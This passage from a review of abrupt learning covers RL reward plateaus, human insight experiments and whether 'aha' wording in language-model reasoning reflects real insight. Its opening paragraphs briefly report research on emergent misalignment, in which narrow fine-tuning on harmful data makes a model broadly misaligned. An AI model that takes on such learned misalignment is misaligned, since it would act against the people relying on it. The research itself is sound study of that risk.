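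Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with the training loss instead of the step number. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules but found no run that was meaningfully better aligned at a similar or lower loss. This suggests that misalignment depends largely on how thoroughly a model has learned the harmful data. Misalignment could still rise suddenly during training, because in some runs the loss fell quickly and then levelled off.

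Zhang and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity on each prompt before and after fine-tuning, and subtracted one from the other. The shifts for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts pointed in similar directions, so narrow training had changed how the model represents prompts more generally. Because they measured only before and after fine-tuning, they can't tell from this comparison whether the shift took five steps or the whole run.

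### Why rewards can stay near zero

In reinforcement learning, a plateau can arise from the way the training program learns from success. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model write several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

credit = reward − average reward of the group

If every answer fails, every reward is zero and so is all the credit, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained on 48 problems per step, with 16 answers to each. If all problems are equally hard, the number of useful ones changes with the success rate like this:

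| Chance that an answer is right | Problems per step with at least one right answer |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 10% | 39 |

At a success rate of 0.01%, the model gets something to learn from about once every 13 steps. At 10%, about 500 times as many problems give it something to learn from. Each success makes further successes more likely, so once successes are frequent enough to learn from, the reward can shoot up without any sudden change in the model's representations.

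### A plateau of 450 steps

Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do before. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players sort robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The model must write a sorting program in an invented language with two main kinds of instruction. One removes a colour from the front of the tape and picks a route based on it, and the other adds a colour to the end. In the main set of problems, the program must accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

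Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, so its average success rate was almost certainly below 0.05%, though not necessarily zero. Rewarding only programs that passed every check led to no improvement. Giving partial credit for each check passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions.

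Sun and colleagues then switched the model trained with partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%. They found similar jumps with a 14-billion-weight model and on other tasks. On a harder set of Manufactoria problems, partial credit never led to a complete solution.

They call the jump grokking, but this model failed on its training problems throughout the plateau, so the jump is more like the one on the parity task.

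One experiment supports the explanation that success was too rare to learn from. Sun and colleagues stored the model's correct answers and put up to three of them back into the group whenever the problem came up again. The jump came earlier, but the rise after it was slower.

Rarity mattered, but so did what the model had learned beforehand. Two preparatory courses were similarly difficult, but only one led to success on the main problems. That course taught the model to recognise patterns in the tape, which the main problems also require, while the other taught it to read the tape as a number.

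All of these results are pass rates, so we can't tell from them whether the model built up the necessary structure gradually over the 450 steps or formed it within a few.

### What the model could do after the jump

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a second task, in which the model writes a program that predicts where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. They trained it on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, such as rotating containers or several balls. The success rate on training problems jumped near step 200, to about 70%. The model then faced four kinds of new test:

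| Test | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| New basic problems | 70–85% |
| Easy, medium and hard versions | 50–75%, 15–50% and below 10% |
| New combinations, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly | near zero |

The model's success on the combinations is good evidence that it had learned more than its training problems, since it had almost never solved such combinations before training. Sun and colleagues point out that code makes combining skills easier, because a program can join a module for gravity to a module for moving walls without any new idea.

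The failure on repeating paths is evidence against the model having learned a fully general rule. A ball on such a path obeys the same laws of collision as any other, so a correct simulator should handle it. The model seems to have learned to write programs that work in typical cases. This procedure has a limited range, like the one transformers learned for two-step questions.

### A theorem about plateaus and jumps

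In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove when training with a reward for the final answer should stall and when it should progress smoothly. In their task, a small transformer starts from a given state and applies a list of L operations in order. It can already apply each operation and only has to learn which one comes next. It gets a reward of 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise.

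Let Δ be the probability that the model gives to the right next state, minus the probability it gives to an unrelated one. If we ignore lucky guesses, then:

success rate ≈ Δ^L

learning signal ∝ Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The first factor makes the signal tiny when the model rarely gets every step right, and the second makes it fade once there is little left to learn. The formulas give these values for short and long problems:

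| Δ | Success, 5 steps | Success, 45 steps | Signal, 5 steps | Signal, 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.004% | 0.066 | 0.000009 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.9% | 0.059 | 0.0009 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 10% | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 64% | 0.010 | 0.006 |

As Δ goes from 0.80 to 0.90, the signal from 45-step problems grows a hundredfold, although their success rate is still below 1%. The arithmetic is the same as for exact-match scores, where all-or-nothing scoring only hid progress. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from the all-or-nothing score, so this scoring slows progress. Huang and colleagues prove that supervised training, which corrects every step, avoids this barrier.

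Training on a mixture of short and long problems can also get past it. Short problems teach the model to find the right operation, and long problems need the same skill. If each level of difficulty is only a few times longer than the last, the longer problems start to provide a signal while the shorter ones still do, and training moves steadily from one level to the next. If the gap is large, the model has almost mastered the short problems before the long ones become learnable. By then the short problems provide little signal, and progress becomes very slow.

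With d possible states, and ignoring logarithms and factors common to both cases, the waits between levels grow as follows:

large gaps: wait ∝ d^(C − 1)

each level R times as long as the last: wait ∝ d^(CR/(C + R) − 1), at most

The constant C reflects how strongly the pretrained part of the network responds to the right operation. If C is 6 and R is 3, the exponents are 5 and 1, which is an enormous difference when d is large. In both cases, once the success rate on a level reaches 1%, it climbs to 99% comparatively quickly.

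During the long wait before reward jumps, the small remaining signal from short problems keeps strengthening the model's attention to the right operation. The theorem therefore describes gradual internal progress followed by a jump in reward, much as the trigonometric circuit formed before test accuracy rose.

The experiments support the first half of this account better than the second. Huang and colleagues trained two Qwen models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the lengths were closely spaced, the models learned them in order. When they were widely spaced, accuracy plateaued for long periods, and on the longest numbers it stayed at zero for all 1,000 training steps. A model that was never going to learn them would have produced the same flat line. When a small transformer was trained on problems of 5 and 35 steps, its accuracy on the longer ones also stayed near zero.

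Huang and colleagues measured how often this small transformer's attention picked out the right operation in runs that each used a single problem length. It did so reliably on 5-step problems and less often on longer ones. For runs with mixed lengths, they plotted only reward, so the claim of hidden progress during a plateau rests mainly on the proof. The proof assumes that problems differ only in length, but real problems can be hard for other reasons, such as needing a rare skill or a search through alternatives.

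### Two overlapping phases

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a plateau. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025, a different group from the one that studied two-step questions) followed eight language and vision-language models as they learned to solve mathematical problems, and described two overlapping phases. The models first become reliable at carrying out steps such as calculations, then improve mainly by trying a wider range of plans.

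To separate planning from execution, Wang and colleagues collected short phrases that recur across many solutions, such as "let's try a different approach", and labelled the tokens in them as planning and all other tokens as execution. Early in training, the models quickly became more confident about execution tokens. Then the planning phrases became more varied, the answers grew longer and accuracy rose. In stronger models, the first phase was short or absent.

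Similarly, planning errors fell more than other errors. Wang and colleagues also tested the importance of planning by changing GRPO to give planning tokens 20% more credit in successful answers and a 20% smaller penalty in failed ones. This raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 24.9% to 31.0%, but the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 8.9% to 8.3%.

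The two phases are a change in emphasis over a whole training run, and all the evidence for them comes from the models' output. Even the growing variety of plans is uncertain, because longer answers contain more planning phrases, and a larger sample of phrases tends to show more variety. Wang and colleagues interpret "aha" moments as the discovery of new strategies, but a model can use a planning phrase more often without representing the problem in a new way.

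## How closely do networks match human insight?

Comparisons between networks and human insight often rely on the shape of a progress curve. *TACIT* (2026) describes a network that gradually transforms an input into a solution. The network made no visible progress for the first 68% of the process, then produced nearly the whole solution within the next 2%. The paper likens this to the impasse, sudden solution and complete solution of human insight, but a curve of that shape can have many causes. Löwe and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving people and small networks the same task and the same test for suddenness.

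### A task with a hidden shortcut

Ninety-nine people watched clouds of moving dots and pressed one of two keys after each. They learned from feedback that one key was for dots drifting north-west or south-east and the other for dots drifting north-east or south-west. Between 5% and 45% of the dots moved together, and the rest moved at random. At the two noisiest levels, people chose correctly 60% and 63% of the time and did not improve with practice.

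The dots were also either orange or purple, at random for the first 400 trials. Then, without announcement, each colour began to go with one key, so anyone who noticed could ignore the motion and get even the noisiest trials right. A rise in accuracy on those trials is therefore good evidence that someone has started to use colour.

This task differs from a puzzle like the nine dots, because participants already have a method that works and nobody has asked them to look for another. Löwe and colleagues treat the delay before someone discovers the colour rule as the equivalent of an impasse. In two further experiments, with 61 and 29 people, they removed the feedback or held back the noisiest trials until later, and many people still switched to the colour rule. The sample was selective, however, because another 96 people failed an accuracy check after the motion trials and did not go on to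 the second part.

### Measuring the switch in people and networks

Löwe and colleagues applied their test of suddenness, a slope steeper than any in a control group, to accuracy on the noisiest trials. The steepest slope of each fitted S-curve is:

steepest slope = m × (final accuracy − starting accuracy) / 4

The parameter m sets how sharply the curve bends. The steepest slope depends on both the size and the speed of the rise, so a rise of 40 percentage points with m = 1 has the same steepest slope as a rise of 10 points with m = 4, although the second is four times as quick. Each slope was corrected for how well the curve fitted. Colour never became useful for the control group.

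The researchers applied the same test to 99 networks, each of which received one number for motion and one for colour. They adjusted the motion input so that, before colour became useful, each network was about as accurate as one of the participants.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switches | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Average delay after colour became useful | 130 trials | 175 trials |
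| Range of delays | 0–300 trials | 100–400 trials |
| Accuracy just before and after the switch | 62%, 83% | 66%, 86% |

Chance can't explain these numbers. The control groups contained 20 people and 99 networks, so if colour had made no difference, about five people and one network would have exceeded the steepest control.

The timing is less precise than the table suggests. The curves were fitted to averages of 15 trials at the noisiest level, and since 30 of every 100 trials were at that level, each average spans about 50 trials. The trial-by-trial records are more informative, and Löwe and colleagues report that people often switched within a few trials, or 15 to 30 seconds.

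### How a gate hides a growing weight

Each network multiplies each of its inputs by two adjustable numbers, a weight and a gate:

answer = sign of (motion gate × motion weight × motion input + colour gate × colour weight × colour input + noise)

If the colour gate is near zero, the colour weight, however large, has almost no effect on the answer. Training penalises the absolute size of the gates but not of the weights, and adds a little random noise to every update.

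While colour is random, the penalty keeps the colour gate close to zero. Nothing comparable limits the colour weight, so noise can accumulate there. At the noise level Löwe and colleagues used, a weight with no such limit would drift about 1.1 from its starting value, on average, over the 800 trials before colour became useful. By then, the colour weights had reached an average size of 1.2 in the networks that later switched suddenly and 0.4 in the others, while the colour gates of the two groups did not differ.

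Once colour predicts the answer, the gate opens if the push from learning exceeds the penalty:

colour input × colour weight × error > penalty strength

The typical colour input was 0.22 and the penalty strength was 0.07. If the error is 0.5, a weight of 1.2 gives the gate a push of 0.13, which exceeds the penalty and opens the gate. A weight of 0.4 gives a push of only 0.04, which is too small to open it. Once the gate is open, the gate and the weight speed up each other's growth, like the two weights in a deep linear network.

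Löwe and colleagues tested this explanation on 99 new networks. Just before colour became useful, they set these networks' weights to the average sizes found in the networks that had switched. The share of sudden switchers rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. Without noise in the updates, no network switched suddenly. Noise only in the colour weights and gates was enough to cause switches, but noise only in the motion weights and gates was not.

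The researchers call the hidden colour weight "silent knowledge". The name is misleading for the period before the rule changed, because colour predicted nothing then, and a large weight was only a chance advantage. The name fits better after the change. In networks that later switched, the gradient on the colour gate rose within five trials of the rule change, well before their answers improved.

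### How much the match depends on the settings

The networks were much less like people when Löwe and colleagues replaced the absolute penalty on gate size with a squared penalty, or removed the penalty altogether. A squared penalty pushes a gate towards zero less strongly as the gate shrinks. At a gate size of 0.01 the push is 0.0007, compared with a constant 0.07 from the absolute penalty, so it can't keep a gate shut for long. Networks with the squared penalty also improved abruptly, but neither alternative reproduced the wide spread of delays or the split between networks that switched and networks that didn't. As a group, the networks trained with these alternatives found the colour rule sooner and did better on the task than those with the absolute penalty.

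The nearly equal totals of 49 and 46 are weak evidence for the model. The share of networks that were sudden switchers rose from none to all as noise increased and fell with a stronger penalty, so other settings would have given a different total. Human totals vary too. *Spontaneous discovery of novel task solutions in children* found that 7 of 22 children and 7 of 21 young adults came to use colour in an earlier task with a hidden colour rule. The stronger evidence is that a single setting produced sudden, delayed and selective switches together.

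The model also doesn't predict which people will switch. Each network had a human counterpart with similar accuracy, but the networks that switched were no more likely than chance to be paired with people who also switched.

The effect was weaker in larger networks. Among networks with a hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons and the same kind of penalty, 18.2% switched suddenly and after a delay. This makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to the simplest design, but the rate is well below that of humans.

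### What the networks do not have to do

The networks improve abruptly even though they follow one gradual learning rule throughout, with nothing that detects an impasse or chooses a new strategy. This is a counterexample to some psychologists' argument that insight must involve a separate process because ordinary gradual learning could not produce abrupt changes. Sudden, delayed and selective improvement is therefore not enough to show that a separate process exists. People may still have one, since two systems can produce the same behaviour in different ways.

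There is also very little in these networks to restructure. By the end of training, the average colour gate of the sudden switchers had risen to 0.7, and their average motion gate was 0.2, compared with 0.5 in the other networks. The sudden switchers had come to rely on a different input, but both inputs were separated and labelled from the start. Someone who solves the nine-dot problem, by contrast, has to notice a possibility that their picture of the problem left out. Löwe and colleagues describe the model both as free of restructuring and as an example of fast representational restructuring. The first description is more accurate for the two-input network.

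### What people said about the switch

After the experiment, 57 people said they had used colour. Comparing their answers with the suddenness test gives four groups:

| | Said they used colour | Said they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Switched suddenly | 39 | 10 |
| Did not switch suddenly | 18 | 32 |

The two measures agree for 71 of the 99 people (72%), compared with about 50% if they were unrelated. The reports seem to be a good guide to whether someone used colour. In the last block before the researchers explained the rule, people who said they had used colour got 91.4% of the noisiest trials right, and the others got 68.7%. The 18 people who reported using colour without a sudden switch may have learned the rule gradually.

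The ten sudden switchers who did not report using colour are harder to explain. Even if none of the 42 people who denied using colour had used it, about two would have passed the suddenness test by chance. The rest may have used colour without realising it, which would fit other evidence that people often explain their own behaviour badly.

Neither measure captures the "aha" feeling. The questionnaire asked whether people had noticed a rule, how long it took them and whether they had used colour, but not what the discovery felt like. *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026) notes that people can also solve traditional insight puzzles without that feeling. Löwe and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour. They remark that present-day machines clearly can't have "aha" moments because they lack awareness of their own thinking, but the experiment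 doesn't test this.

### Brain activity at the moment of insight

Brain scans give more direct evidence of restructuring in people. In *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025) scanned 31 people as they tried to identify objects in Mooney images, which are photographs reduced to patches of black and white. A viewer may see only blotches at first, then suddenly recognise a dog or a snail. After each answer, participants rated how sudden, pleasant and certain it felt, and the researchers added the three ratings into one insight score.

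For each image that a person identified correctly, researchers compared the pattern of brain activity half a second after the image appeared with the pattern when the person pressed a button to report a solution. In two of six visual regions, the pattern changed more when the insight score was higher.

The size of a change in brain activity doesn't show what the new patterns represent, so Becker and colleagues also tested this. They used two networks, AlexNet, trained on pictures, and Word2Vec, trained on text, to estimate how similar the pictured objects were, then checked whether similar objects also produced similar brain activity. When the insight was stronger, this correspondence increased more between the two moments in the same two regions. The activity had come to reflect what the objects were, as expected if the viewer had reorganised the image.

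The effects were small, and the study can't show how fast the change was. It compared two moments, and people typically took 3.5 seconds to find a correct answer. The scanner also measures blood flow, which lags several seconds behind neural activity. Widely spaced checkpoints cause the same problem in studies of networks.

*Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning* cites an earlier study by Hsieh, Vul and Kanwisher that supports the idea that the representation changes while the picture stays the same. After people understood a Mooney image, their brain activity for it was closer to the activity for the ordinary greyscale photograph than to the activity for the same Mooney image before they understood it.

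In rats, a change inside the brain can come before the change in behaviour. Powell and Redish (2016), in *Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex*, recorded from a region at the front of the brain while rats changed strategy. When the rule for getting a reward changed, activity related to strategy shifted after the rats had learned of the change but before they acted on it. When the rats changed strategy on their own, the activity also shifted before their behaviour did. The dot-task networks also began learning about colour before their answers improved, but this similarity doesn't show that the mechanism is the same.

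In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) looked for a closer link between the model and the brain. Ninety people did the dot task before and after a 20-minute nap, and the analysis included 68 of them. Those who reached N2, a deeper stage of sleep than N1, were more likely to discover the colour rule afterwards. The researchers had predicted that N1 would help and N2 would hinder.

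The researchers connect sleep to the model because sleep may weaken links between neurons across the brain, roughly as a penalty shrinks a network's weights. In an exploratory analysis, the overall slope of the brain's electrical spectrum predicted insight better than sleep stage alone, and other researchers have indirectly linked that slope to such weakening. But in the networks, a stronger penalty made sudden switches rarer and later. If sleep works like a stronger penalty, the simplest form of the model would predict fewer discoveries after a nap rather than more.

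### "Aha" feelings about wrong answers

On the Gestalt view, insight turns a badly organised problem into a well-organised one, so it should always produce a correct solution. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, tested whether people have the "aha" feeling only about correct solutions. They showed 70 students 37 filmed magic tricks and asked them to work out how each was done, without giving feedback on their answers. Some students had "aha" experiences about wrong explanations, but on average these felt less pleasurable, sudden and certain than those about right ones.

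A sudden sense of being close to an answer is not a reliable sign that the answer is correct. Danek and Wiley cite an experiment by Janet Metcalfe in which people repeatedly rated how near they felt to a solution. The ratings jumped before 76% of correct answers, but also before 52% of incorrect ones.

Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced false insights in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*. In one trial, students studied words such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", then saw the letters of "endanger" scrambled to look like "gardener". The 150 students gave a wrong answer with an "aha" feeling on 37% of trials with misleading anagrams like this one, compared with 7–9% for other anagrams. Part of the gap arises because students solved fewer of the misleading anagrams. But the misleading cues also made an "aha" more likely when students failed,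 with rates of about 44% for misleading anagrams and 14% for random ones on trials without a correct solution. The false insights felt nearly as strong as the true ones, with average ratings of 5.8 and 6.1 out of 10.

*The Aha! Glow* reviews evidence from magic tricks, anagrams, ambiguous pictures and other problems, and finds that solutions with an "aha" are consistently more likely to be correct. In the study of Mooney images, people gave high insight scores to 65.3% of their correct identifications and 40.5% of their wrong ones, so a high score multiplies the odds of being right by about 1.6. That would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 62%. Becker and colleagues left wrong answers out of their brain analysis, so it remains unclear whether a false insight involves a similar reorganisation around the wrong object.

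The feeling can also make an unrelated claim seem true. In an experiment that Grimmer and colleagues describe, people were more likely to judge a statement true if it contained an anagram that gave them an "aha" moment, although solving the anagram gave them no evidence about whether the statement was true. *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* raises the possibility that "aha" moments merely accompany changes of belief, but this experiment suggests that they can also influence belief.

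## Do "aha" passages in a model's reasoning show insight?

People sometimes have an "aha" feeling about a wrong answer. A language model can also write "aha" in its reasoning trace, whether or not it has found anything. Researchers can count such passages, check whether the answers that contain them are right and, in open models, examine the internal activity that produces them.

### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

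The best-known example comes from R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it with GRPO, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer.

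An intermediate version of R1-Zero was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The passage is weak evidence of insight, although DeepSeek presents it as an example of a model learning to rethink. Before this, the model had squared both sides twice and reached an equation containing x⁴. Afterwards it squared both sides again and suggested doing so a second time, and the printed excerpt ends there, without a clearly new approach or an answer. Treating a as the unknown instead of x would have been a new approach, and it gives a quadratic equation whose only usable solution is a = x² + x + 1.

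DeepSeek also uses "aha moment" for a sudden increase in the word "wait" during training. A word can become common quickly without any sudden change inside the model. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds that an answer contains "wait" by 1.01. The share of answers containing the word takes about 470 steps to rise from 0.1% to 10%, then about 440 more to reach 90%. On a graph, the first period looks like a plateau and the second like a jump, although every step had the same effect on the odds.

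DeepSeek caused another jump, in both scores and answer length, when it doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. DeepSeek's account of the training covers scores, answer length and wording, none of which shows how the model represented a problem. It also doesn't compare the accuracy of answers with and without "wait".

### Why a shift within an answer is a different event

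The quoted passage and the rise of "wait" over training are different kinds of event. A language model chooses each token using probabilities that depend on two things:

next-token probabilities = f(weights, text so far)

Only the text changes while a model writes an answer. A fresh copy of the model, given the same text up to "wait", would have the same probabilities for what comes next. If a model has a one-in-eight chance of finding the right approach, finding it once does not improve its chance on a new attempt. A person who has solved the nine-dot problem, by contrast, will usually remember the solution.

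A shift within an answer could still partly resemble human insight if the model comes to represent the problem differently partway through. This is possible because new text changes the model's internal activity, but showing that it happens requires measuring that activity.

### Reflective wording before reinforcement learning

*Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a pilot study by Zichen Liu and co-authors that found self-reflection at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning had changed the model, so that training can't have created the reflective wording found there. The paper also cites an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's method in which a model learned complex self-correction without ever announcing an "aha", which suggests that the wording and the behaviour can occur separately.

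*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) reports the same early wording in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both images and text. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem in MathVision, a set of illustrated maths problems, and searched them for phrases such as "re-evaluate" and "re-check". They did the same for two models that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning.

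| Model | Answers with reflective wording | Accuracy of those answers | Overall MathVision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (original) | 6.07% | 20.17% | 24.87% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6.59% | 18.98% | 26.61% |
| MM-Eureka | 11.98% | 18.68% | 28.36% |

Reflective wording became more common and overall scores rose, but answers containing that wording became slightly less accurate. This is good evidence that the wording is a poor sign of better reasoning. It doesn't show that reflection did harm, because a better model may solve easier problems directly and use reflective wording mainly on hard ones. In the same study, models could also learn the structure of written reasoning from examples with wrong solutions.

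### Counting shifts in a million traces

A phrase search can't distinguish a change of approach from a verbal habit. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tried to detect changes of approach directly. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on maths, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of a car's way. They also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on maths. At each checkpoint, the models answered every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its next token), which produced more than a million traces.

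Under d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's formal definition, a problem has an "aha" moment only if the model failed it earlier, rarely shifted on it earlier, and does better when it does shift. Each condition has a threshold, which is 1/8 by default. With eight answers per problem, a single right answer or a single shift at any earlier checkpoint therefore rules the problem out. These moments remained rare even with looser thresholds. Across all checkpoints and temperatures, the formal detector flagged only 1.79% of samples.

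Even the flagged cases may not involve insight. In one of them, the model had to minimise 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d for positive a, b, c and d that add up to 1. In one of its eight answers, it first concluded that the minimum was infinite, then switched to a standard inequality between averages and got the right answer, 64. This was the only answer with a shift and the only right one. It looks like a real correction, but with one shift and one right answer among eight, the two would coincide by chance an eighth of the time.

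A trace counted as containing a shift only if it had a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and GPT-4o found a substantial change of plan. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. On 20 traces, GPT-4o matched the human volunteers' majority label 90% of the time (kappa 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With so few traces, the true rate of agreement could plausibly lie anywhere between 70% and 97%. The volunteers agreed with one another only 70% of the time, so people also find these shifts hard to identify.

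Requiring a cue word could miss some shifts. Human readers found none in 100 answers without cue words, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Labelled shifts were no more common than that in the small Qwen model's maths answers, so there could be as many shifts without cue words as with them.

### What the lower accuracy means

GPT-4o found shifts in 6.3% of all traces. They did not become more frequent with training, and answers containing them were usually less accurate:

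| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, maths | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 7B, maths | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 8B, maths | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

About 70% of the shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. This distorts the small Qwen model's combined accuracy, which was 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without, because the first figure comes mostly from failed Rush Hour attempts and the second from a mixture of all three tasks.

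The maths results avoid this problem, but models may change approach more often on harder questions, so d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also compared answers to the same question. On maths, this reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8 for the small Qwen model, from 38 to 8 for the larger one and from 18 to 5 for Llama. Difficulty seems to explain much, but not all, of the gap. On crosswords at the lowest temperature, answers with a shift were 28 points more accurate than those without, but the difference fell to 0.3 points when comparing answers to the same clue.

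Even this comparison can't show that shifts do harm, because a model may change approach when an attempt is already going badly. Suppose attempts that start well succeed 60% of the time without a shift, while attempts that start badly succeed 10% of the time if the model persists and 25% if it changes approach. Changing approach helps the bad attempts, but if most answers without a shift started well, answers with a shift will still be less accurate on average. A better experiment would restart the model many times from the point just before a shift, and compare continuations that change approach with those that don't.

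The training was also much less effective than DeepSeek's. It raised accuracy on maths from 31% to 35% for the small Qwen model, from 62% to 66% for the larger one and from 40% to 48% for Llama. Training that improved the models so little may also have done little to make their shifts useful, so these results are weak evidence about larger models with longer training.

The models' maths answers were also limited to 750 tokens, so a model that abandoned one method halfway could run out of space to finish another. R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 tokens even before DeepSeek raised it. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, with matching prompts, it got only slightly more than half of the MATH-500 problems right. R1-Zero had scored 77.9% on the harder AIME, so the test conditions probably held DeepSeek-R1 back. Their paper also gives two inconsistent rates for DeepSeek-R1's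 shifts on MATH-500, at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the detailed results.

Some of the shifts may not have been spontaneous, because the crossword instructions told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" and try another method whenever a check failed.

### Asking the model to reconsider

In a separate experiment, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro let a model answer, then queried it again with the same settings and added the prompt "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The small Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected about 50,600 wrong answers and changed about 23,500 right answers to wrong ones.

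The gain depended on the model and the task. On a smaller sample of maths answers, the larger Qwen model gained 6.0 points, but Llama lost 4.2 points. On crosswords, the small Qwen model gained less than half a point, and on Rush Hour it gained almost nothing.

Uncertainty may matter too. The researchers measured it by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is zero when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. On maths, the small Qwen model gained 15.4 points on the fifth of its answers with the highest entropy and 5.8 points on the rest. But after controlling for the problem and whether the first answer was right, they found no clear link between entropy and accuracy on the second pass (p = 0.15). A smaller test with three other wordings of the request found a strong link, so the role of uncertainty remains unsettled.

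All the wordings were requests to reconsider. A neutral sentence would have been a useful control, to show whether the request itself matters or any second pass would have helped. Either way, the experiment shows that some models can improve an answer when told to try again, but not that they can recognise for themselves when to do so.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that spontaneous shifts are symptoms of unstable behaviour. Their own results on maths fit this poorly, since the small Qwen model shifted less often when its entropy was high. A more cautious conclusion is that shifts were rare in these models and gave no reliable benefit.

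### Looking inside the models

Yang and colleagues looked for internal differences between models that write "aha" passages and models that don't. The first group was four models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by fine-tuning them to imitate R1's answers. The second was four ordinary models of similar sizes. All eight solved puzzles about who was lying, based on what several people said, and puzzles about combining given numbers to reach a target.

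The distilled models often began sentences with "Wait", "Hmm" or "Okay", while the ordinary ones more often used words such as "First" and "According". Sentences with human-like reflection generally had a lower average probability, so the distilled models were less certain when writing them. The models' uncertainty rose with difficulty on the number puzzles but fell on the puzzles about liars, perhaps because they repeated more of the given information on the harder ones.

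In the distilled models, the early layers clearly separated easy problems from hard ones, and later layers blurred the distinction. In the ordinary models, the distinction usually became clearer in later layers. Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the "aha moment" makes hard problems look simpler to the model and simple ones harder.

That interpretation goes beyond the evidence. The two groups differ in their training, their tone and the length of their answers, and any of these could affect the later layers. Yang and colleagues also suggest that the distilled models' preference for "I" over "we" indicates greater self-awareness, but a model trained to imitate R1 would copy its pronouns anyway.

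Comparing two groups of models also can't show that anything changed inside a model when it wrote "wait". To test this, researchers could record the model's internal activity just before and after a shift in its reasoning, and compare the difference with the change across an ordinary sentence in the same trace. If the activity changed more across the shift, they could suppress that change and see whether the model still switched its approach.

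### Better answers that models find and drop

Jiachen Zhao and co-authors, cited in *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), also found that some steps that look like checking or revision barely affect a model's final answer. Guo and colleagues studied what happens between a reflection and the final answer, using 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. These puzzles suit the purpose because solvers often have to reinterpret a clue. The models averaged 0.53 "aha" moments per rebus, compared with 0.03 per MATH-500 problem.

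Guo and colleagues split each trace into steps and recorded the model's candidate answers, the clues it had used and how well the two fitted together. They then scored each state:

quality = (answer + evidence + consistency) / 3

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. A wrong answer with half the evidence and partial consistency scores (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33. A right answer with most of the evidence and full consistency scores (1 + 0.75 + 1)/3 = 0.92. A passage counted as a substantive "aha" only if it had an earlier state to revise, an identifiable trigger, a real revision and evidence for it.

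Final accuracy ranged from 14.2% to 57.2% across eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The models failed to adopt between 7.7% and 60.2% of the better states they found. Doubao 2.1 Pro, for example, failed to adopt 653 of 1,084. In 32.7% to 66.9% of the traces where a model explicitly detected a conflict, it then made no effective revision.

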